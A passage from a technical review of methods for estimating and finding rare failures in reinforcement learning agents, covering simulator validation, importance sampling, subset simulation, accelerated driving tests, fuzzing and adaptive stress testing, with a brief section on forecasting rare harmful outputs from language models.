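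The built-in score also rejected 115 of the 195 trials that the stricter test accepted, 73 of them because resetting the scene had triggered collision warnings. Overall it counted 156 successes, or 13.5%, which is not far from the correct 16.9%. Only 80 trials passed both checks, but the total looks plausible because the false successes and false failures partly cancel out.

A check can also be too easy to pass. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed. The car passes whether it was driving carefully or ignoring the light. The paper therefore recommends testing in situations that force the car to change its behaviour in a way the tester can observe.

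Testers can find such errors with little effort by watching some of the episodes, and they should include successes as well as failures. In the J-turn study, watching a few of the "successful" runs at 18 m/s would probably have revealed the error.

### Two runs on a real car

Any error in the simulator's physics is present in every simulated episode. An agent that learns to exploit the error during training may score better because of it, and a test in the same simulator will not expose this.

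Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns in an empty car park with a Mini Cooper they had fitted with sensors and a steering robot. Because a failed J-turn could roll the car over, they chose conditions that the simulation predicted would be safe, with a low reverse speed of about 6 m/s. The car turned 179.3° and 170.7°, both within the tolerance, and stayed stable.

Other measurements did not match. The next table compares the real runs with the averages for accepted trials in the simulator.

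| Measurement | First real run | Second real run | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.55 | 4.88 | 17.03 |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The simulated car had 3.5 to 11 times the sideways acceleration of the real one but leaned only about a tenth as much. The simulated runs were faster, which could explain part of the difference in acceleration. But a real car leans more when its sideways acceleration is higher, so the two simulated values cannot both be right. In simulated runs under the original tuning conditions, acceleration reached about 4.9 g, which no tyre could produce on asphalt. The simulated suspension seems to be too stiff.

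This defect was present in all 1,152 simulated trials, so the 16.9% is uncertain too, and a real car might pass in more or fewer of the conditions. The real runs suggest that the simulator predicts the change of heading fairly well, at least at low speed, but not the forces on the car or how far it leans. They give little evidence of how often the turn would fail, because two successes out of two are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78% by the zero-failure bound, and both runs came from conditions the simulation had marked as safe.

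### Widening the test distribution

One response is to let the seeds vary these conditions as well. The tester gives $\varphi$ a probability distribution $P_\varphi$, so that each seed draws, for example, a road friction along with the starting position. The failure probability becomes

$$p = \mathbb{E}[c_\varphi(X, Z)], \qquad \varphi \sim P_\varphi,\ X \sim P_X,\ Z \sim P_Z,$$

and all the earlier limits apply to this wider distribution. Such a test can expose a fragile agent very quickly. If a tester had drawn ten conditions at random from the J-turn grid, the chance that all ten would pass was about 1 in 50 million.

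Wider tests can also separate agents that score similarly on the usual test. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to throw a ball, then multiplied its starting values by up to 100. The average return fell from −49.7 to −58.9 for agents with 100 training seeds, and from −53.7 to −70.7 for agents with ten. For robots that follow instructions, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) provides 10,030 tasks that vary seven factors, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction.

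Someone still has to decide which conditions to vary. Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose theirs by working through the physical ways a J-turn can go wrong. They state that their list is incomplete, and it leaves out faulty actuators, sensor errors and other traffic. The grid didn't vary suspension stiffness either, although the real runs later cast doubt on it. Testers also can't randomize anything the simulator doesn't model.

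Testers also choose how widely to vary each condition. A test with too narrow a range hardly differs from training, while one with too wide a range includes situations that no controller could handle, such as a car that cuts in when there is no longer room to brake. Li, Sifakis and colleagues warn that such impossible tests lead to unjustified rejections. Results can depend on the range chosen. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects by 0.3 units, one of their three models could still do some of the tasks, but at 0.5 units all three failed.

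Developers may also train for the wider test. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 82.3% success on LIBERO-Plus after training on tasks from that benchmark's training set. This shows that the model can learn to handle the benchmark's seven kinds of change, but it is weaker evidence about changes outside the benchmark.

The tester has to decide how often each condition should occur. The J-turn grid gives fog the same weight as clear weather, so 16.9% is the share of grid points that passed, not the chance of success on a real road. Leaving out the half-second wait would raise it to 22.6%. The tester could leave it out because no real car drops onto the road just before a J-turn, or keep it as a stand-in for other unsettled starts, such as a car that has just hit a bump.

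If the weights match real use, rare conditions such as icy roads again get very few episodes.

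## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A random test with very few icy roads may record no failures, even if the agent can't handle ice. The zero-failure bound still gives an upper limit on $p$, but a tester choosing between two agents, or predicting how many accidents a fleet will have, needs an estimate of $p$ itself.

When random testing estimates $p$ from $N$ episodes, the standard deviation of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, and dividing it by $p$ gives the relative error:

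$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\hat p)}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

When the failure probability $p$ is small, the relative standard error of its estimate from $N$ independent episodes is close to $1/\sqrt{pN}$. Since $pN$ is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, that requires a million episodes. In their review of aircraft collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues consider a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If one encounter in a billion ends this way, a 10% relative error takes 100 billion simulated encounters.

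### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws hard scenarios more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a second distribution $Q$, called the proposal, that favours hard scenarios.
2. Draw $N$ scenarios from $Q$ and run the agent once on each.
3. Give each scenario the weight $w(x) = p_X(x)/q(x)$, where $p_X(x)$ is its probability (or density) under the test distribution and $q(x)$ the same under the proposal.
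4. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by $N$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ failed and 0 if not.

If the proposal draws a scenario 50 times too often, each failure there counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the agent fails on scenario $x$. The average of $\hat p$ over many repeats of the test is then

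$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p_X(x)\,f(x) = p.$$

The factor $q(x)$ cancels only where it is positive, so the proposal must have some chance of drawing every scenario in which the agent can fail.

Suppose that 0.1% of scenarios are hard, and that the agent fails in 10% of the episodes that start from them and in no others. Then $p$ is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who knows which scenarios are hard can draw only from those, and every weight is then 0.001. In 900 episodes the agent fails about 90 times, and the estimate is 0.001 × 90/900, again 1 in 10,000. The relative error is $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1 \times 900)}$, or 10%, the same as with a million episodes drawn at random from all scenarios.

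### A second hard region

Suppose the tester has overlooked a second region, which holds 0.02% of scenarios and in which the agent always fails. The true $p$ is then 3 in 10,000. The 900 episodes never enter this region, so they still give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 with an apparent relative error of 10%. Running more episodes sampled the same way would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would stay near 1 in 10,000.

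The tester could check the supposedly easy scenarios by random testing, but the agent would have to get through about 300,000 of them without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they add less than 1 in 100,000 to $p$. That would undo much of the reduction from a million episodes to 900, which is possible only because the tester already knows where the agent doesn't fail.

A common precaution is to draw part of the sample from the test distribution, which keeps the weights bounded. If the tester runs 1,800 episodes, half from the hard region and half from the test distribution, no weight can exceed 2. The estimate is correct on average, but there is an 84% chance that none of the 900 episodes from the test distribution lands in the second region. The tester then gets about 1 in 10,000 as before, which is a third of the true rate. If one does land there, that single failure has a weight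 of 2 and raises the estimate to about 12 in 10,000, four times the true rate.

The average weight is a partial check on whether the proposal covers the whole test distribution. If it does, the average should be close to 1. In the first test, every weight was 0.001, which shows that the test covered only 0.1% of the distribution. In the mixed test, however, the average is close to 1 whether or not any episode lands in the second region.

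### The best proposal

If the outcome depends only on the scenario, the ideal proposal draws only failing scenarios, in proportion to their probability. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single episode gives the exact answer. Using this proposal requires already knowing $p$, but practical proposals can aim to approximate it.

Often the same scenario can end in either failure or success. Uesato and colleagues proved that the variance of the estimate is then smallest when the proposal $q(x)$ is proportional to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The proposal affects the variance only through the sum of $p_X(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$ over all scenarios, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this choice minimises that sum.

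Sampling in proportion to $\sqrt{f}$ instead of $f$ can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose two kinds of scenario are equally common, and the agent always fails in the first but fails only 1% of the time in the second. Sampling in proportion to $f$ draws the first kind 100 times as often, so failures of the second kind hardly ever appear in the test, and each one has a large weight. Sampling in proportion to $\sqrt{f}$ draws the first kind only 10 times as often and reaches the same precision with about a fifth of the episodes.

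### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Both rules need $f(x)$, which the tester doesn't know. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed how to approximate it for an agent that rarely fails. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, each for fewer than 300,000 episodes. The median humanoid then fell once per 110,000 episodes. Testing it for as long as it had trained would produce about three falls, far too few to teach a neural network which starting postures are dangerous.

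Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, and the training records contained those falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure predictor on the last 200,000 training episodes. It estimated the probability of a fall from the starting posture, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.

They use a simple case to explain why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is a product, $f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ describes how dangerous the posture $x$ is and $h$ describes how clumsy the agent $\theta$ is. An agent that falls 100 times as often provides examples for learning $g$ 100 times as fast. $h(\theta)$ is still hard to learn for the final agent, but an error in it multiplies every prediction by the same factor and cancels out of the estimate.

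The estimate itself takes three steps:

1. Draw a posture from the test distribution and keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, using the predicted $f$. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
2. Run the agent from each posture kept. If it falls, add $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ to a running total.
3. Divide the total by the number of episodes, and multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over a large sample of postures from the test distribution.

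Discarding postures is cheap because the predictor scores one much faster than the simulator can run an episode.

The study also tested agents that drove a simulated car, and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. The next table gives the number of episodes needed to find a failure (median over five agents) and to estimate $p$ (at 95% confidence).

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
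|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate $p$ within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: estimate $p$ within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |

Uesato and colleagues searched for humanoid failures by drawing 10,000 postures, running the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until the agent fell. The search took 6 minutes on average, after 70 minutes of training the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours. The predictor reduced the work of finding a failure more than 3,000-fold but the work of estimating $p$ only 34-fold, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to include every important kind.

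They also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. Random testing could not rank 36 of the agents because none of the 36 had failed by the end of the 500,000-episode test. With the predictor, they could pick an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select. Taking the last agent saved would not have worked either, because reliability rose and fell during training.

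### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

The method assumes that the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues compared their estimates with reference values from long random tests, of 20 million episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for driving. The estimates approached the reference values in both tasks. If the predictor had badly undersampled some common kind of failure, a few very large weights would have scattered the estimates widely. The assumption therefore held well enough for these agents, but the humanoid check took over 1,000 times as many episodes as the estimate it confirmed, which is too many for someone testing a new agent.

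The same study also shows that failures can change during training. The researchers reran the postures that had caused falls in training. For the median humanoid, this found a fall after about 10,000 episodes, but one of the five agents had learned to cope with all its old failures and still fell from other postures. The predictor did better because it generalised to postures that resembled the old ones. It would not have helped if the new failures had looked entirely different.

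*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a controller for a simulated four-legged robot on 119,920 matched runs. The newer version succeeded in 681 runs that the older one had failed, but failed in 335 that the older one had completed. Chance may explain some of the 335, because the two robots can meet different terrain once their paths diverge. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* that failures found in a cheaper stand-in, such as a simulator or a related policy, often don't occur in the system that matters.

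When the predictor gives a dangerous posture too low a score, the estimate usually comes out too low, as in the example with two regions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk. They also designed the humanoid's predictor to give higher probabilities to postures unlike any in its training data. They suggest spending half the episodes on random testing and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone, but it offers little protection against an overlooked failure that is very rare.

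### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting, which engineers also know as subset simulation, needs no weaker agents. It needs a score that shows how close each episode came to failure. If an agent has to pass a series of levels on the way to failing, $p$ is a product of much larger probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{passes level } k \mid \text{passes level } k-1).$$

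Corso and colleagues describe a version that sets the levels as it goes. Applied to CartPole, with the largest angle the pole reaches as the score, it works like this:

1. Run 1,000 episodes from random starting positions and rank them by score.
2. Keep the 100 episodes with the largest angles. The smallest angle among them becomes the first level, which an episode passes with a probability of about 10%.
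3. Copy the 100 starting positions until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy slightly at random several times, rejecting any change that brings the angle back below the level.
4. Rank the new episodes, set the next level, and repeat until the level reaches the failure limit of 12°.

With four levels that each have a probability of 10%, $p$ is 1 in 10,000. If the 1,000 episodes at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 19%. Random testing would need roughly 280,000 episodes to match that. The real error is larger because copies of the same starting position remain similar. Each change also requires an episode, so making ten changes per copy brings the total to 31,000 episodes.

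The choice of score matters as much as the choice of proposal does in importance sampling. A CartPole agent might fail by letting the cart drift off the track while holding the pole upright. A score based only on the pole's angle would discard those episodes at the first level. Scoring each episode by whichever limit it came closer to would fix this, if the tester knows about both kinds of failure. Some failures give no warning, such as a crash caused by a sensor that cuts out.

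The cross-entropy method uses a similar series of levels to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling. In each round, the tester keeps the 1% to 20% of scenarios that came closest to failure, fits a distribution to them with weights that correct for how they were drawn, and samples the next round from that distribution. Testers have used the method on aircraft collision avoidance systems, where the miss distance between two aircraft is a natural score. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether each episode failed, so they rejected both methods for their agents. The humanoid's lowest head height might have served as a score, but they did not test this.

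Even a proposal that reaches every failure can give useless estimates. Suppose wind strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent fails in all winds above some strength. A normal proposal with the same mean can draw any wind strength, but if its standard deviation is less than about 0.71, the weights grow so quickly with wind strength that the variance of the estimate is infinite. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, first look for a proposal that covers the failures and then restrict its shape so that the variance is finite. They note that a finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of episodes.

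### Accelerated driving tests

In traffic, the danger depends on what other drivers do throughout the journey as well as on the starting positions. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to those drivers' decisions. A model built from recordings of real traffic gives the natural probability of each manoeuvre. The test makes some dangerous manoeuvres more likely, and the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios for all its decisions:

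$$W = \prod_t \frac{P(u_t \mid h_t)}{q(u_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $u_t$ is the manoeuvre at time $t$ and $h_t$ is everything that has happened before it.

Such products can quickly become very large. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 150 decisions multiplies to 1.6 million. Feng and colleagues therefore let the surrounding cars drive naturally most of the time, and changed the odds of their actions only for selected cars at selected moments. They trained a neural network to choose the cars and moments that would make the final crash estimate most precise. Because most of a drive contains no danger, the network trained only on the critical moments. In a related task of provoking crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps from the training data.

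The main simulated test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car under test crashed in about 1 in 6 million ordinary episodes but 1 in 310 accelerated ones, so each accelerated crash counts on average as about 1/20,000 of an ordinary crash. Estimating the crash rate to within ±30% took 190 million ordinary tests or 91,000 accelerated ones, a 2,100-fold reduction. The same surrounding drivers also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving system without retraining, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing. Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two closed tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic.

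They also reported a failed variant, in which the network learned from data that its own latest policy had generated. The surrounding cars caused more and more crashes as training continued, yet the weighted estimate fell below the true crash rate. The researchers could detect this because they had run 234 million ordinary episodes for comparison. Someone who had only the accelerated test could easily have mistaken the rising number of crashes for progress.

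The correct version reproduces the crash rate in the traffic model, which may differ from the rate on the road. If real drivers cut in more often than the model assumes, every weight for a cut-in is too small.

### Weighted tests on robots

He and colleagues used the same kind of weighting for a four-legged robot trained with reinforcement learning. At each step, the test could place one of 10,000 bumps or hollows in front of the robot, differing in position, width and height. It used a predictor trained on earlier runs to choose dangerous ones more often. From 119,990 weighted episodes, He and colleagues estimated that the original controller failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed about 280,000 episodes to produce 100 failures. After six rounds of further training, the estimated failure rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000.

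The second figure is less certain because the same predictor determined which terrain the robot trained on, when it should switch to a specially trained controller, and which terrain it was tested on. If the predictor underestimates the risk of failure on some kind of terrain, the robot gets little practice there, may not switch controllers, and rarely encounters that terrain in the test. A separate predictor for testing, or a large random test, would be more likely to reveal this error.

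He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate was 11.15% for the original controller (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.72% for the final one (1.3% to 6.6%). For 50 ordinary trials at the first rate, the interval would be about ±9 points, so the weighting seems to have helped. But the weights were very uneven. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

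$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

which equals the number of trials when all weights are the same. Here it was 12.4, so a few trials dominated the weights. The intervals come from resampling the 50 trials, which can't allow for a heavily weighted failure that none of them happened to produce.

### Language models

Developers of language models have turned to the same tools, because a model that answers millions of requests a day can show a one-in-a-million behaviour daily. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), named after a success rate of 99.999%, found that models' rare errors concentrate in certain regions of a benchmark's parameter space. It uses the cross-entropy method to sample those regions more often, and mixes in the original distribution to limit the weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead keeps the prompt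 fixed and estimates how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful reply. It warns that if the proposal gives too little probability to some harmful replies, the weights can become very large or the estimate can collapse.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small sample of queries to a much larger one. For each query in the small sample, they measure the probability $p_i$ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so they convert only the largest to scores, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score increases. They extend this line to predict the largest probability in the larger sample.

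For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries triggers the behaviour one time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 triggers it one time in a thousand. Extrapolating on this scale means taking the square root of the largest probability for each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is about 3% for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and 18% for the most dangerous of 100,000.

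In the experiments, such forecasts predicted the appearance of several unwanted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as had been tested. The assumption could still fail if the danger comes from an unusual kind of query missing from the sample, because the ordinary queries then provide no information about that part of the tail. It could also fail if users start deliberately searching for dangerous queries.

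### Pairing a simulator with the real system

Simulated episodes are cheap but may be wrong, while real ones are trustworthy but expensive. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine them by running some scenarios in both. Let $F_i$ be the real result in scenario $i$ and $G_i$ the simulated one, for $n$ paired scenarios, and let $G'_j$ be the results of $k$ further scenarios that run only in simulation. The estimate of the real average is

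$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

The second sum uses the many simulated runs, and the first corrects them with the real ones. If the paired scenarios happen to be unusually hard, the simulator's results show this and the formula adjusts for it. The simulator can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because the bias appears in both sums and cancels. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance is

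$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large number of simulated runs, 100 paired tests are as precise as 526 real tests alone. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only 133. In experiments on driving and on a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found that pairing consistently reduced the uncertainty of the estimated average.

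The method suits averages, such as how closely a robot follows its commanded speed, but helps much less with rare failures. At $p$ = 1 in 10,000, estimating $p$ with a 10% relative error takes a million real episodes, and even a correlation of 0.9 reduces that only to about 190,000. If none of the real tests fails, the data show no correlation, so $\beta$ and the estimate of $p$ are both zero. Luo and colleagues state that rare, severe outcomes need separate tests.

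Parashar and colleagues adapt the correction for that purpose. Their method compares real and simulated results for similar scenarios, predicts which untested scenarios will fail in the real system, and tests those next. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other methods of choosing tests. It does not estimate $p$, because it selects scenarios for their predicted danger and variety without weighting the results by how often those scenarios occur.

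## Searching for failures instead of sampling at random

Estimating the failure probability requires a weight for every scenario. A developer who mainly wants to see how an agent fails can drop the weights and use the result of each episode to choose the next scenario. This is guided search, and it can have one of three goals.

Falsification means finding any failure, since one is enough to disprove a claim that the agent never fails. In many settings, however, a search can always find some failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the agent's lane at the last moment, when no driver could avoid it. They therefore look for the most likely failure, given a model of how often each event happens. Developers who want to repair the agent usually look for many different failures, because they learn little more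 from a hundred nearly identical crashes than from one.

### A fuzzing loop

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where testers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted it to trained agents. Their tool changes only the starting scenario and then lets the agent run undisturbed:

1. Draw a pool of random scenarios and run the agent on each.
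2. Give each scenario a sensitivity score. Change the scenario slightly at random, and divide the resulting change in return by the size of the change.
3. Pick a scenario from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Mutate it by adding a little random noise, and run the agent on the result.
5. If the agent fails, record the failure. Otherwise, add the mutated scenario to the pool if its return was lower than the original's, or if the episode went through an unfamiliar sequence of states.
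6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the time runs out.

The pool gradually fills with scenarios that the agent handles worse and worse. Pang and colleagues call the rule about unfamiliar sequences "coverage guidance".

The loop works best if the return falls as the agent gets closer to failing, but in CartPole every successful episode has a return of 500, even if the pole almost fell. A mutated scenario has a lower return only if the agent fails, so most sensitivities are zero and the returns can't guide the search. A tester can fix this by replacing the return with a safety margin that measures how close the pole came to falling. Some older falsification tools minimise this kind of margin, which Lee and colleagues call a robustness measure.

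### Adaptive stress testing

Fuzzing changes how an episode starts, whereas adaptive stress testing changes what happens during it. At every time step, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement, and the agent under test responds. Choosing the disturbances is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out the reward for it, which in simplified form is

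$$R_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent has failed,} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if time has run out without a failure,} \\ \log P(a_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $P(a_t)$ is its natural probability, $\alpha$ is a large penalty, and $d$ is how far from failure the episode ended. The optional term $\beta d$ helps guide the search early on. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the total reward for a failing episode is the log probability of its sequence of disturbances. If $\alpha$ is large enough, any episode that fails scores higher than any that doesn't, and the most likely failure scores highest.

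In the CartPole example, the disturbance is an extra push on the cart at each step. Suppose natural pushes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so a push of size $a$ contributes $-a^2/2\sigma^2$ to the reward, plus a constant. Suppose also that the pole falls after either ten pushes of $1\sigma$ in the same direction or one push of $5\sigma$, in episodes of equal length with no other pushes. The ten small pushes reduce the reward by 5 in total, and the large one reduces it by 12.5. The small pushes are therefore $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800, times as likely, which makes them the better answer.

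A simulator of aircraft encounters has too many sources of chance to control one by one, so the search algorithm gives it a new random seed at every time step. Neighbouring seeds have unrelated effects, which means the algorithm can't improve a seed by changing it slightly. But using the same seeds in the same order replays the same episode. If two aircraft come close together by step 20, the algorithm can keep the first 20 seeds and try new ones for the steps after that.

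Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to find near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X. The method builds a tree of possible continuations and uses most of its runs on the branches that have scored best so far. Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor in parallel to look for encounters in which only ACAS X failed.

Other search algorithms can also find failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than tree search, and that those failures were more likely to occur. All these searches receive less reward for unlikely disturbances, whereas a trained opponent may do anything the rules allow.

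Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. But this bound applies to each exact sequence of disturbances, not to $p$, the total probability of failure. If the most likely failing sequence has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other failing sequences are almost as likely, $p$ is about 1 in 1,000. The search can also get stuck on a failure that isn't the most likely, and then the bound is wrong even for single sequences.

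### Whether coverage guidance helps

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five agents and found more than 80 failures in every one. Without coverage guidance, the tool found far fewer. On a neural network version of an aircraft collision avoidance system, the version without coverage guidance found hardly any new failures after the first four hours, while the full version found 37 more. They concluded that coverage guidance made the search more efficient.

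The study did not properly compare fuzzing with random testing. The closest comparison is with the two hours of random sampling that filled the initial pool. For one driving agent, this sampling produced one failure, while the 12 hours of fuzzing produced about 162.

Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues examined the code and found several bugs. In a game where three agents navigate together, the pool stored the last state of each episode instead of the first, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended. The sensitivity calculation for the same game never applied its random change. For a two-legged walking robot, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

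The comparison was also doubtful. The published code included a version without coverage guidance for only one task, and that version still wasted time computing coverage that it then ignored. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original experiments put the simpler version at the same disadvantage. When they fixed the code and removed the unnecessary computation, the simpler version found more failures on three of the four tasks.

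They then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more on aircraft collision avoidance. Coverage guidance more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

Guidance by return worked better, with both versions beating random testing on six of the seven tasks and tying with it on Lunar Lander. The tie is surprising because the failures there cluster in one corner of the map, where a search should find them easily. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their own Lunar Lander test, successful landings from the middle of the range also had low returns, so following low returns could lead a search away from the failures.

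### Twelve hours of fuzzing against random testing

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must cross rough ground without falling. In CARLA, a car must reach its destination without a collision. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the next table gives the average number of distinct failures found over five repeats.

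| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz (looks for different behaviours) | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model (generates scenarios with a diffusion model) | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz (favours novel scenarios) | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz (cuts short episodes that resemble earlier ones) | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

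MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three tasks, though its lead on CARLA is uncertain because its count had a standard deviation of about 160 between runs. Kang and colleagues used a version updated after the replication, so this result is not evidence that the original coverage guidance works. The other four methods all found fewer failures than random testing on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and two of them also did on CARLA.

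Random testing did well partly because it spends no time choosing scenarios. On MountainCar it ran 627,000 episodes, compared with 446,000 for MDPFuzz. Per episode, MDPFuzz found 1.4 times as many failures as random testing on MountainCar, 1.8 times as many on BipedalWalker and 2.3 times as many on CARLA.

These gains are tiny compared with those of Uesato and colleagues, whose search found a humanoid's first failure after 33 episodes, where random testing needed 110,000. But a search can find at most one failure per episode, so if a fraction $p$ of random episodes fail, it can't beat random testing by more than a factor of $1/p$. The agents in this benchmark failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random episodes. The highest rate was on CARLA, which limits the gain there to a factor of about 14. At these rates, testing 300 random seeds gives at least a 96% chance of finding a failure on each of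 the three tasks.

The result therefore doesn't apply to rare failures. Random testing ran about 2,400 CARLA episodes in 12 hours. If the agent failed once in 100,000 episodes, that many episodes would have a 2% chance of including a failure.

The testers also learned less than the counts suggest. Two failures counted as distinct if they differed at all in the starting scenario or what happened afterwards. On MountainCar the fuzzers changed only the car's starting position, so thousands of "distinct" failures can come from a few short stretches of the valley.

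Kang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar failures. On CARLA, grouping by the car's behaviour gave an average of 6.2 groups for random testing and 2.0 for MDPFuzz. Grouping by starting conditions reversed the order, with 2.0 groups for random testing and 4.0 for MDPFuzz. Behaviour seems to be the better guide to causes. In BipedalWalker, for example, the robots in one group fell forwards and those in another fell backwards. The methods found failures in starting scenarios that hardly overlapped, so each method missed most of what the others found.

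### Agents that fail about once in a thousand episodes

Lin and colleagues tested stronger agents, which failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of 100,000 random episodes. They also proposed a method called Prior Random Testing. For each starting variable, the tester names the value at which the task looks hardest, usually one end of the range. The method then places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones, starting near the values the tester named.

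Suppose one variable ranges from 0 to 1, with tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at about 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that at about 0.5. With several variables, the method chooses values one variable at a time, because finding the largest gap in many dimensions is too slow. It spreads tests evenly after starting with some in places where failures are suspected, but it isn't strictly a guided search because it doesn't use the outcomes of earlier episodes.

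The next table gives the average number of tests needed to find the first failure, over 20 repeats.

| Method | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

On CartPole, where every success has the same return, MDPFuzz kept mutating scenarios that the agent handled easily, and it needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. On Mountain Car, the return was a good guide because scenarios with low returns surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. That number doesn't appear to include the 2,000 successful episodes that Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz to start with. Random testing would find about one failure on average in 2,000 episodes with this agent.

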